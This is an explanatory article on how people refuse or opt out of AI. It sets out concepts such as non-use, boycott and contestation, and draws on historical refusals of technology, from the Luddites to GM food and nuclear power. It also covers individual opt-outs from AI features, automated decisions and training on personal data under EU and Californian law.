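# Public refusal and opt-out movements as a constraint on AI deployment

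## What it means to refuse a technology

Refusing a technology means deliberately deciding, alone or with others, not to use it, supply it, work on it, host it or be subject to it. People who refuse artificial intelligence (AI) include artists who will not use image generators and residents who block data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. These refusals affect deployment, which means putting an AI system into use as a product, a built-in feature or part of an institution's decisions. A company that deploys AI needs customers, revenue, staff, training data and sites for its computers, and people can withhold each of these.

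Not using AI is different from refusing it, as four hypothetical residents of one town illustrate. One has never tried a chatbot. Another found an AI assistant switched on in her email program and turned it off. A third cancelled his chatbot subscription in protest at how the company collects its training data, and wrote to the company to explain why. The fourth uses a chatbot at work every day, but voted against a data centre on the edge of town. A poll on AI use would count the fourth resident as a user and the first as a non-user, even though the fourth has refused something and the first may not have.

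Public refusal is something people do, for example when a community refuses a technology as an act of resistance. AI engineers also use "refusal" for a chatbot declining a request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracks chatbot refusals but acknowledges that communities can refuse a technology too.

### Related terms

Non-use is broader than refusal because it covers not using a technology for any reason, including lack of access, interest or skill. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 40.5% of those who did not use chatbots had never heard of them or could not use them, while 59.5% stayed away by preference or because they saw no use for them. Seeing no use for a technology is not the same as refusing it, so the 59.5% includes both refusers and people who are uninterested. *Four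 Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) applies a stricter test. Some students with low reliance on AI decide case by case, based on the task and the instructor's policy. "Principled non-users", 13.0% of those who answered the open-ended questions, had already decided against using it on ethical, environmental or epistemic grounds and did not reconsider when facing a deadline.

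Disliking a technology does not reliably predict whether someone abstains from it. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States about generative AI. One felt neutral about it but had never used it. Another strongly disliked it and still used it on rare occasions.

An opt-out includes people by default and leaves them to remove themselves, while an opt-in excludes them until they agree. The woman with the email assistant refused it by opting out. Other customers who left the assistant running may have wanted it, or may never have found how to turn it off.

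A boycott is an organised refusal to buy from a company, meant to change what the company does. Sweidan and Ejercito (2022), in *Non-user*, describe it as a collective form of voluntary non-use, in which some participants stop for a while and others for good. A person who cancels a subscription in protest is boycotting only if others are leaving too.

Contestation is an explicit demand for change, directed at those who build or run a system. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases of contestation. They left out manifestos, scholarly critiques and general online discussion because these put no actionable demand to a specific target. Contestation and refusal overlap only in part. British students who forced the withdrawal of an algorithm for grading A-levels, the school-leaving exams, were contesting a system that had already graded them.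 Activists who blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri were both contesting and refusing, because they demanded that the centres not be built. Someone who quietly decides never to use a chatbot is refusing it but not contesting it, because they demand nothing from those who build or run it.

Refusal only withholds something from a system, while sabotage damages or corrupts it. Artists' tactics against generative AI include both. Taylor and colleagues distinguish data strikes, in which people delete or withhold their data, from data poisoning, in which they share inaccurate or subversive material for models to train on. Some fan fiction writers have refused by taking down their public stories, while others have come closer to sabotage by writing sexually explicit stories to spoil the training data.

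### From laggards to refusers

Early research on how technologies spread paid little attention to refusal. Diffusion theory, which studies how innovations pass through a population, supplied the term "laggards". *Social media's have-nots* (Page, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2018) points out that this label implies non-users are future users who have not adopted yet. Researchers who used the technology acceptance model, a standard tool in information systems research, likewise looked for factors that lead people towards or away from eventual adoption.

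Part of the reason was that policymakers and scholars regarded access as a benefit, so a person without it looked deprived. Designers needed to find customers, and Sweidan and Ejercito note that designers called non-users "potential users". Another reason was that non-use is hard to observe. A website's owner can count visits, but not the people who thought about visiting and decided against it.

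Science and technology studies, the field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other, began to treat non-users differently around the turn of the century. Kellner, Massou and Morelli (2010), in *(Re)Examining the Non-Use of ICT*, give much of the credit to Sally Wyatt, who drew on work by James Katz and Philip Aspden. In October 1995, Katz and Aspden surveyed Americans by telephone and found as many former Internet users as current ones, about 8% each. A year later, current users had reached 19% and former users 11%. People were leaving the Internet even as its use grew rapidly, and hardly anyone had asked them why. Kellner and colleagues also cite a 2009 survey in which 21% of 2,253 Americans did not use the Internet. Half of these non-users gave lack of interest as their main reason, ahead of cost.

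*Non-Users Also Matter* (Wyatt, 2003) sorts non-users by whether they had used the technology before and whether they stayed away by choice.

| | By choice | Not by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | Resisters | The excluded |
| Used it, then stopped | Rejecters | The expelled |

The excluded may lack a connection, money or skill. The expelled have lost access they once had, for instance by leaving an employer that provided it. Cheaper access or a training course may help both groups but does not answer a resister's objection.

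Wyatt held a driving licence and could afford a car but had never owned one, which even environmentally minded colleagues found bizarre. Cars still affected her, since she breathed their exhaust and sat in buses behind them. In *AI Refusal*, Lynch and Dekeyser (2026) similarly argue that a person may decline to use a generative AI tool and remain bound to institutions that the tool is reshaping. They therefore treat refusal as an orientation towards a technology, which need not end in complete separation from it. People may refuse the software itself or the working conditions that come with it.

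Wyatt's table has needed additions. Page and colleagues interviewed 17 people who called themselves social media non-users and found that many used it for work; they counted only socialising as use. Baumer, Ames and colleagues (2015), in *Why study technology non-use?*, draw attention to the "lagging resister", who wants to stop using a technology but does not. Usage figures do not distinguish such a person from a satisfied customer. Someone who keeps using a tool for fear of losing their job also lacks informed refusal, the right to say no with full information and without penalty.

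Two of the four townspeople, the woman with the email assistant and the man who cancelled, are rejecters. The person who never tried a chatbot is either a resister or excluded, depending on the reason. The voter is a user, so the table does not include him.

### Refusal as an assertion

Anthropologists have studied refusal as a political matter, in which non-use was never the main issue. In *Mohawk Interruptus*, Audra Simpson (2014) studies Kahnawà:ke, her own Mohawk reserve community in what is now southwestern Quebec. She describes how its people insist on their own Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) system of government and refuse Canadian or American citizenship. Their refusal causes everyday difficulties, such as longer waits at the border.

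In a later essay, *Consent's Revenge* (2016), Simpson calls this refusal both a stance and a theory of the political. She argues that the surrounding states expect Mohawks to consent to the taking of their land and to their own elimination as a people, and to regard the matter as closed. Voting or paying taxes as Canadians would mean going along with that. By declining, the people of Kahnawà:ke maintain that another political order exists and never lapsed. Simpson prefers "refusal" to "resistance" because accounts of resistance, in her view, again let the state determine what matters.

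Carole McGranahan draws a similar conclusion from Tibetan refugees, who have collectively refused citizenship in South Asia since 1959. *Refusal and the Gift of Citizenship* describes refusal as ranging from an effort to redirect an expectation or a relationship to an outright rejection of the expected responses and the rules of engagement. Both anthropologists hold that a refusal asserts something, and that an observer who records only a negative reaction misses part of its meaning.

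Not all scholars of refusal emphasize opposition. Elisa Sobo, who studied parents who refuse vaccines, argues in *Theorizing (Vaccine) Refusal* that refusal is more about avoidance than active opposition, and that it often begins long before anyone says no. The disagreement probably reflects the different cases they studied. A nation that declines another state's passport is making a claim to sovereignty, while a parent who puts off a vaccine appointment may be making no public claim. Most people who switch off an AI feature are surely more like the parent, so it would be a mistake to treat every changed setting as a political statement.

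Still, Simpson's account captures a distinction that the language of consumer choice misses, between rejecting an offer and rejecting the other side's standing to make it. An illustrator who haggles over a licence fee for training data accepts that her drawings are for sale to AI companies, while one who won't discuss a fee is asserting that hers were never for sale. The man who voted against the data centre did not go as far as the second illustrator, because by voting he accepted the town's right to decide, and he would presumably have had to live with the result if he had lost.

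### Exit and voice

A company may not learn what people mean by refusing its technology. The usual terms for this problem come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A customer who thinks a firm's quality has fallen can use exit or voice, which Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman summarize as withdrawing demand from the firm and supplying it with information. For Hirschman, voice included any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs "rather than escape from" it. Loyalty makes people less likely to exit.

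Lowenstein (2025), writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, illustrates the difference with an overcooked hamburger. A diner who complains to the waitress has made the problem clear, though she may ignore the complaint. If the diner simply never comes back, the owner has to guess whether the hamburger was the reason. The same is true of the cancelled chatbot subscription. If the man had left without a word, the company could not have distinguished him from a customer who had found a cheaper rival, and it might have responded with a discount. But he explained in his letter that he objected to the company's data collection.

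Another advantage of voice is that people can use it again, whereas exit, as Lowenstein notes, rules out using voice later. A boycott softens that trade-off because its organisers state a demand as they leave and may return if the company meets it.

Hirschman came to the subject through a case in which exit failed. He wanted to know why the Nigerian railways competed so poorly with lorries. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the reason was that the commercial shippers with the most reason to complain had quickly switched to lorries. This removed the likeliest complainers, and the managers had little reason to mind the lost business because the government owned and subsidised the railways.

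Where leaving is harder, people may complain more. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (2017), Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman found that people sent major US airlines more tweets when punctuality got worse, especially where the airline ran a large share of the flights in a market. This fits their model, in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets. A low cancellation rate in a market with few suppliers is therefore weak evidence that customers are content.

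### What people can withhold

Exit and voice describe customers and members, and many of the people who can obstruct an AI system are neither. A more inclusive way to sort refusals is by what the refusers hold back:

- **Themselves.** People decline to use a system, or to let one assess them.
- **Their money.** Subscribers cancel and shoppers buy elsewhere.
- **Their work and data.** Employees will not build a system, or writers and artists keep their output away from those who would train on it.
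- **Their permission.** Voters, councils and public bodies deny a site, a permit or a contract.

Refusers' leverage is the loss they can impose by withholding something, and it varies a good deal with what they withhold. One person who turns off an email assistant has little effect on the company, while a council can stop a project by denying a building permit. Classifying refusals by what people withhold also includes the voter whom Wyatt's table left out, since he withheld permission but kept using the product.

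Some acts fit under two headings. An artist who deletes her portfolio from the web withholds data, because anyone gathering images for training will no longer find hers. She also withholds herself, because she has left the places where people look at art and talk about it. Leaving is a significant step for the artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed, because their work depends heavily on relationships with other people.

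As a constraint on an AI developer, the artist's deletion of her images counts as withholding data, because the images are what the developer wanted from her. It would count as withholding oneself if she objected to the site itself, for example because it had filled up with generated pictures and she no longer wanted to be part of it. In either case, she loses her audience on the site the same day, while the developer keeps any copies it made before the deletion and loses only what it might have collected afterwards.

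## What earlier refusals of technology achieved

People refused machines and products long before AI, and enough time has passed in the older cases to see the results. Historians and social scientists have closely studied machine breaking in the English textile districts, rural Americans' hostility to the car, a consumer database that Americans asked to be left out of, genetically modified food in Europe, and nuclear power. Refusers did not get rid of the technology everywhere in any of these cases. Their gains were narrower and depended a good deal on who made the final decision.

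### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817 in the name of Ned Ludd, a probably fictional leader. The movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-worked frames, and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The original Luddites were more selective than the modern use of "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes new technology suggests. Hobsbawm (1952) points out in *The machine breakers* that the East Midlands knitters attacked old frames as well as new ones, because they wanted to force concessions from employers on wages and other terms. They resented employers who paid below the customary rate, hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship or sold "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from wide pieces of knitted cloth. They often spared the frames of employers who kept to the old standards.

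The knitters broke frames as well as stopping work. The town clerk of Nottingham explained why in a letter of 1814. Knitters were then on strike against a firm whose workers mostly owned their frames, which made the firm vulnerable to a strike. Most other firms controlled their knitters by renting frames to them. The clerk thought destroying the frames was probably the most effective way to put pressure on those firms. Hobsbawm adds that strike-breakers couldn't run a broken machine, which mattered a lot to badly paid workers who lived scattered across villages and had no strike fund.

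The government deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Parliament made frame breaking a capital offence in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January. Neighbours were more sympathetic. According to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, though plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames. The state had sided less firmly with employers in the past. When weavers in the West of England rioted in 1726 and 1727, ministers urged both sides to settle, and Parliament approved a collective agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted.

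Historians disagree about what machine breaking gained. Hobsbawm argues that "collective bargaining by riot" worked at least as well as any other method available to weavers, seamen and coalminers before national trade unions existed. He was writing against the view that it was futile, and quotes a 1950 history that called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie", or peasant revolt. Northumberland miners who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s won a sizeable wage rise. Wiltshire shearmen, who finished woollen cloth by hand, delayed mechanisation in the county with their attacks in 1802. Farm labourers destroyed threshing machines across southern England in 1830, and the machines did not return on anything like the old scale. Later historians, including Malcolm Thomis, have credited the Luddites with much less, at best some short-lived local concessions.

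The disagreement is partly about which events to count. Hobsbawm's best examples come from before 1811 or after 1817, and he accepts that the Luddites themselves were quickly defeated. He also concedes that nobody can separate what the workers achieved from what employers were inclined to do anyway. In 1830, for example, some farmers left their threshing machines outside for the crowd to destroy.

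His account of timing is more useful for later cases. Employers tended to install machines in good years, when work was plentiful and opposition was hard to organise. By the time trade declined, new recruits were already running them. The hand workers could still damage the machines, but could no longer stop production by walking out.

### Farmers, cars and telephones

The first cars in the American countryside mostly carried rich city people out for a drive. They frightened horses, killed chickens and made it dangerous for farm women to take a buggy to town. Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, describe how farmers, who had built and maintained many of the roads and regarded them as their own, tried to keep the "devil wagon" off them. Some counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned cars, and Vermont required someone to walk ahead of each one with a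 red flag. Farmers near Sacramento acted on their own in 1909, digging ditches across several roads and trapping thirteen cars.

The campaign collapsed soon afterwards. In the summer of 1908 the National Grange, a large farmers' organisation, resolved that the car was a permanent part of modern life with a right to use rural roads. City demand for luxury cars was drying up, so manufacturers designed cheaper ones for rural buyers. Ford's Model T, introduced in late 1908, sat high enough to clear rutted roads and was easy to repair. By 1920, 30% of farm households owned a car, against 24% of other households. Many farmers seem to have objected to other people's cars, and to cars that were no use on a farm.

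They used the car in ways its makers had not intended, however. A farmer would jack up the back axle, run a belt from one wheel and use the engine to saw wood, shell corn or drive a washing machine. When a farm newspaper asked seven manufacturers about this in 1906, six were firmly against it, mainly because it could damage the engine or gears. Smaller firms saw a market, and Kline and Pinch counted 22 that sold kits for turning a car into a tractor. Most of these kits came out in 1917. Ford threatened to drop dealers who converted its cars into trucks, but it also brought out a truck and a tractor of its own.

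Kline (2002), in *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity*, finds a similar pattern with the telephone and electricity. Farmers cut down telephone poles that companies had put on their land without a legal right of way. The dispute largely ended when locally owned co-operatives took over the job. Companies also tried to stop farm families from listening in and chatting on shared party lines. They failed, and AT&T designed a telephone that would still work with that many people on the line. Farm women were reluctant to give up wood and coal stoves, which also heated the kitchen, so manufacturers sold a stove that was half electric. Despite this resistance, the share of American farms with electricity rose from about 13% in 1930 to 93% in 1954.

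Kline's term "transformative resistance" covers three kinds of conduct: opposing a technology's arrival, buying only some of it or none, and using it in ways its promoters had not prescribed. The second kind is so broad that a family that bought an electric iron and a radio but no toaster counts as resisting, although Kline acknowledges that money was a major reason for not buying in the 1930s. Much of this non-use involved no deliberate refusal. The telephone and the stove are better evidence, because in each case a manufacturer changed the design to suit what people insisted on doing.

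Adoption could also go backwards. Fischer (1987), in *Technology's Retreat*, notes that a million fewer American farms had a telephone in 1940 than in 1920. Farm incomes were low for much of that period, so the figure alone does not show how many families no longer wanted a telephone and how many could not afford one.

### Lotus MarketPlace: Households

In 1990 the software company Lotus announced MarketPlace: Households, a $695 set of compact discs that small businesses could use to make their own mailing lists. It covered 120 million people in 80 million households, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Target Marketing* (1990). A nursery, for example, could select single-parent families within two miles and print address labels for them. The data came from Equifax, one of the three largest American credit bureaus, which had taken the names and addresses from people's credit reports.

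The people listed on the discs were not the intended buyers, so they could not hurt the product by declining to buy it, but they could ask by letter or free telephone call to be removed. *Policy to Avoid a Privacy Disaster* (Culnan, 2019) traces how the news spread after a *Wall Street Journal* article that autumn. Readers shared it on internet mailing lists and discussion groups, and someone circulated the email address of Lotus's chief executive, Jim Manzi.

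The usual figure for the response is 30,000, but accounts differ on what was counted. Culnan writes that about 30,000 people asked to opt out. Garfinkel's April 1991 article *New Privacy Threats* reports more than 30,000 requests for removal by January. Reason's *Secrets for Sale* describes some 30,000 letters of complaint, many of them emails. A lot of the messages were probably both complaints and opt-out requests. By any of these counts, about one in 4,000 of the people listed had objected.

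Lotus and Equifax cancelled the product on 23 January 1991, two months before it was due to ship. In their announcement, which Forrette (1991) reposted as *Press Release of Lotus Decision on Household Database*, they cited public concern and misunderstanding, and the "substantial, unexpected additional costs" of dealing with privacy. They maintained that the product had adequate safeguards. Manzi added that it was not part of Lotus's core business and that a long fight over privacy would hurt the company.

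Honouring opt-outs was expensive partly because the data was on discs. Lotus could leave a name off the next quarterly edition but could not remove it from discs customers already had, whereas a firm that kept a mailing list on its own mainframe could delete a name at once. The objectors also had more leverage than their numbers suggest, because the disc product had yet to earn anything and was putting sales of Lotus 1-2-3, the company's flagship spreadsheet program, at risk. Some objectors used 1-2-3, and Garfinkel reports that they threatened to stop buying it.

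Some of the anger was based on mistakes. One man complained that the discs would publish people's actual salaries, when they held only broad income ranges. But the critics also had a sound objection, since people had given information to get credit and Equifax was selling it for marketing without their knowledge.

Cancelling MarketPlace did little to the wider trade in personal data. As Garfinkel points out, businesses could already buy the same information elsewhere, and MarketPlace differed mainly in how much publicity it got. Equifax went further in August 1991, when it stopped selling marketing data except for credit-related purposes, and it later urged Congress to make its competitors do the same. Five years later, Americans had to object again, this time to a new database of personal details sold by the information company Lexis-Nexis, which received a flood of deletion requests, as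 the Los Angeles Times' *Deluged Lexis Purging Names From Database* (1996) reported.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have altered or inserted, for example so that a plant survives weedkiller. American GM soya began to reach Europe in 1996, mixed with ordinary soya, and went into a wide range of processed foods. Many Europeans distrusted it but had no easy way to tell which products contained it. Major British supermarkets later removed GM ingredients from their own-brand foods.

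Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own products in May 1998, according to Just Food, a trade news site. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's followed within a day of each other in March 1999. FWi's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999) reports that they joined Carrefour of France, Migros of Switzerland and other retailers in a consortium to find GM-free supplies. Tesco, the biggest British chain, did not follow until the end of April. By then, every major supermarket chain in the country had a policy favouring GM-free ingredients, according to FWi's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999).

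The supermarkets said they were following their customers, which was only partly true. Tesco acted after a survey in which one customer in four wanted GM products off the shelves. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, but when the Lords asked how many, the answer was a rather small percentage. The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets* adds that even fewer customers positively wanted GM food. Dropping GM ingredients therefore pleased a worried minority and annoyed almost nobody, which largely explains why retailers did it. The change was also manageable, because just over 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products contained modified soya or maize, according to The Independent.

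A few firms were making this choice for most of the country. Tesco, Sainsbury's and Asda together held about 60% of the grocery market, according to market research from 2000 cited by the campaign group GMWatch in *Tesco and Asda act to phase out meat and dairy products*. Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, argues that the structure of the industry was a primary reason for the European campaign's success. Schurman and Munro, in *Targeting capital*, found that a similar movement in the United States had a negligible effect in the same years, and they also trace the difference to the food industry. The Sentience Institute, a think tank, concluded from the case of GM food that campaigns affect a technology more readily when the buyers in a supply chain put more pressure on the sellers than the sellers put on them.

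The supermarkets' refusal had limits. Sainsbury's announced in July 1999 that its own-brand products were free of GM ingredients, but it could not promise that its meat came from animals raised on non-GM feed (Houchin, 1999, *Sainsbury brand goes GM-free*). European farmers have fed imported GM soya to their animals ever since.

Some European governments also refused GM crops. A new crop needed approval at European Union (EU) level, and a large enough minority of member states could hold it up. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* calls this a rare case in which consumer and environmental groups deflected the European Commission from its aim of introducing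 GM foods, and attributes it to peculiar circumstances that were unlikely to last.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 its panel ruled that the EU had operated an undeclared moratorium on GM approvals, causing "undue delay", and that bans by six member states were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and its ruling did not oblige supermarkets to stock it. Approvals had already resumed, under the stricter labelling rules that five EU governments had wanted. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of GM crops, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory.

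### The cost to people who did not refuse

The most serious charge against the European refusal is that it harmed poor farmers and their families. Robert Paarlberg, an American political scientist, has argued that African governments copied European caution under the influence of aid donors, campaigners and export markets, and so denied their farmers crops that could have helped them. In 2002 Zambia turned away GM maize sent as food aid during a famine. Its officials cited health concerns and also feared that GM maize would get into local crops and endanger exports to Europe.

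Golden rice is the most disputed example. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced in 2000 that they had engineered rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade's delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India. In 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to end its opposition. Greenpeace answered that golden rice remained unproven and that better diets and vitamin supplements already worked.

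Whether campaigners caused the delay to golden rice depends largely on whether the crop was ready to grow. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study agriculture and technology, attributed the delay to problems with breeding. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and an improved one arrived only in 2005. The International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding it into Asian varieties, later reported lower yields in trials than farmers got from comparable local rice. Any estimate of lives lost that assumes the rice was ready from the start is therefore likely to be too high. But protesters did wreck a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, and after the government approved the rice in 2021, opponents went to court and got the approval revoked in 2024.

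The charge against European shoppers is weaker for golden rice than for export crops, because Tesco's customers were never going to buy golden rice and Filipino farmers did not need them to. A Zambian official worried about maize exports had a more direct reason to care what Europeans would eat. In both cases, the people who stood to lose most had little say in the refusal.

### Nuclear power

Similar movements opposed nuclear power in several countries during the 1970s, so their results can be compared. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt (1986) compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany and attributed much of the difference in results to political institutions. He asked how open each system was to new demands, for instance through its parties and legislature, and how capable the state was of carrying out its policies. A centralised government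 with influence over industry made the state more capable, while independent courts and divided authority made it less so.

| | Strong capacity to carry out policy | Weak capacity to carry out policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new demands | Sweden | United States |
| Closed to new demands | France | West Germany |

French opponents of nuclear power had few official ways to influence policy, so they turned to mass demonstrations. One protester died when police used grenades at the Creys-Malville reactor site in 1977. The state and its electricity company went ahead with little change, and by 1985 reactors supplied nearly two-thirds of France's electricity. In Sweden, the political parties took up the issue and the government put it to a referendum in 1980. The winning option allowed twelve reactors, six of them already running, and promised to close them eventually.

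American opponents of nuclear power could intervene in licensing hearings and go to court. They rarely changed national policy, but they could delay individual plants and raise their cost. West German opponents at first had little access to the political parties and relied on protest and lawsuits. Local people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the utility never built it. According to Kitschelt, both countries drifted towards stalemate because the state could neither satisfy the movement nor carry out its nuclear programme.

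Four countries are too few to isolate the effect of institutions. American utilities were also cancelling reactors because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing had become expensive. France had little oil or coal, which gave its government a strong reason to persist with nuclear power. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, studied 18 wealthy countries before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. He found that institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, conflict among elites and how feasible the movement's goals were. He also found that the most helpful political conditions varied with the goal.

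### Conditions for an effective refusal

These histories suggest four conditions that make refusal more likely to stop or change a technology. The conditions are hypotheses, because each case had several causes and historians are more likely to write about a dramatic refusal than one that faded. Later comparative studies of abandoned AI systems provide a separate check.

Refusal campaigns seem to benefit most from a concentrated buyer. A handful of British supermarkets could remove GM ingredients from most of the country's shopping, including that of people who had never complained. The car had no equivalent buyer. Each farm household decided for itself, so no large buyer could sustain the refusal once a cheap and useful model appeared. Lotus does not fit this pattern, because its objectors were not buying the product they opposed. Their influence came from buying another Lotus product, which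 suggests that a company with an established business to protect may be vulnerable to objections from its existing customers.

Refusers also did better where an official body had the power to block the technology and was willing to use it. Five European governments could stall GM approvals for years, whereas French opponents of nuclear power had no comparable body on their side. Official power can also be used against refusers. Parliament had once approved the weavers' terms, but in 1812 it made frame breaking a hanging offence.

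The third condition is that whoever makes the decision has a substitute they find acceptable. Tesco could replace genetically modified soya with ordinary soya, and farmers in 1830 could go back to hiring cheap winter labour to thresh by hand. Farmers could also use horses instead of cars, but they came to prefer cars.

Finally, refusing a technology appears to be easier before its developer has spent its money. Lotus had not yet shipped MarketPlace: Households, while Swedish voters were deciding about reactors that were already running. Opposition can also influence early investment. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that the movement against biotechnology made investment look more uncertain and led some firms to shift money away from projects at home. Other firms, which made decisions differently, reacted less. Opponents can sometimes still win after the money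 has been spent. Austria had finished building its Zwentendorf nuclear plant when 50.5% of voters rejected it in November 1978, and the plant never opened.

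## Opting out as an individual

Most of the refusals that changed earlier technologies had many people or an institution behind them, but one person can opt out of AI alone, usually through a settings menu or a form. People who opt out may want to avoid AI features in products they use, AI decisions about them, or AI training on their personal data. Opting out of one has little effect on the others. A man who turns off the assistant in his email may still have software score his loan application, and a company may already have trained a model on his old public posts.

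### AI features in products

Companies often switch new AI features on for everyone, and they decide how hard it is to remove them. Neither the EU nor the United States gives customers a general right to a version of a product without AI.

The number of steps needed to opt out therefore varies a lot. In early 2026 Mozilla added a single switch to its Firefox browser that blocks all its generative AI features, including future ones. Leaving Microsoft's Copilot assistant was harder. Microsoft added Copilot to its subscription office software and raised the price. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued, alleging that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million subscribers to believe they had to pay more or cancel, when they could also keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Subscribers allegedly saw that plan only after they had started to cancel. Microsoft apologised the following month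 and offered refunds to people who switched. Until then, Microsoft's figures would have counted anyone who missed the cheaper plan as a paying Copilot customer.

Turning a feature off normally stops it from working on new material. How long the company keeps data determines what happens to text the feature has already processed. Users can't tell from a missing button what still runs on the company's servers. Turning a feature off also doesn't affect those that other people use, such as a colleague's AI note-taker in a video meeting.

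### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. Regulators and the EU's highest court treat this as a ban, so people don't have to opt out. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the decision was made under a contract or by agreement, the person can still demand that a human review it.

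The ban covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a company can escape it by having an employee approve what the software recommends. But courts have looked at how much the employee contributes. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that humans played little more than a symbolic role in some of Uber's dismissals of drivers. The EU's highest court ruled the same year that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

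A rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether software made the decision. The GDPR lets people request their data and an explanation of the logic involved, and Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that planned changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data rights. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already loosened its version of Article 22 through a 2025 act that lets organisations make most kinds of significant decision by software alone if they inform people and offer human review.

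From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to tell people before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. People will be able to opt out, and a business that has already begun processing their data will have 15 business days to stop. A business need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision, and some hiring and admissions decisions are also exempt. The state's privacy agency and attorney general can enforce the rules, but individuals cannot sue under them.

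### Personal data used for training

Companies commonly train AI on people's data unless those people object. When Anthropic changed the terms of its chatbot Claude in August 2025, it asked users whether it could train on their conversations and preset the switch to yes. Users who turn it off later keep new conversations out of future training, but Anthropic does not remove old ones from models it has already trained. Removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult, and the surest method is to retrain the model without it.

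The main European dispute was over Meta's announcement in 2024 that it would train AI on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts on the basis of "legitimate interest". This legal basis lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a lawful purpose, needs the data for it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Campaigners filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed opt-in consent, and Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. That December, European regulators jointly concluded that legitimate interest could justify AI training in some circumstances.

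Meta began training AI on users' public posts on 27 May 2025, after notifying users and offering them an objection form. On 23 May, a court in Cologne had refused a German consumer organisation's application for an injunction, partly because users could object or make their posts private. Neither option does much to help someone without an account who appears in a friend's public post, because Meta did not notify that person and they do not control the post.

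Users who object rely on Article 21 of the GDPR, which requires a company to stop processing their data unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue. The company assesses the objection first, though a regulator can demand its records and order it to stop the processing. Users have no practical way to check whether the company has complied, because outsiders can't reliably tell from a finished model whether a particular post was in its training data.

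EU governments want to settle the legal question in the companies' favour. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a larger package (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their text would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, according to the German news article *Daten-Omnibus* (KIberblick, 2026). noyb (2026), the Vienna privacy group behind the complaints against Meta, called this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. However, member states kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, so the law would still cover the same kinds of information (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

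None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate. The Commission's draft would also give people an unconditional right to object to AI training, which would be stronger than Article 21, under which a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. California's privacy agency considered letting people opt out of having their data used to train decision-making systems, but dropped the idea from its final rules. Writers and artists can protect their works with other tools, such as copyright reservations and blocks on web crawlers.

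### How defaults and friction change the numbers

Few AI companies publish how many people opt out, but public health systems do. Their figures show that participation depends heavily on whether people who do nothing are included or left out.

Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* summarises a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 58 studies of this default effect, with 73,675 participants. In choices between two options, people picked the preselected one 27% more often on average, partly because changing it takes effort and partly because they may read it as a recommendation. However, *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) notes that in some of these studies the default had no effect or even a negative one, and that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

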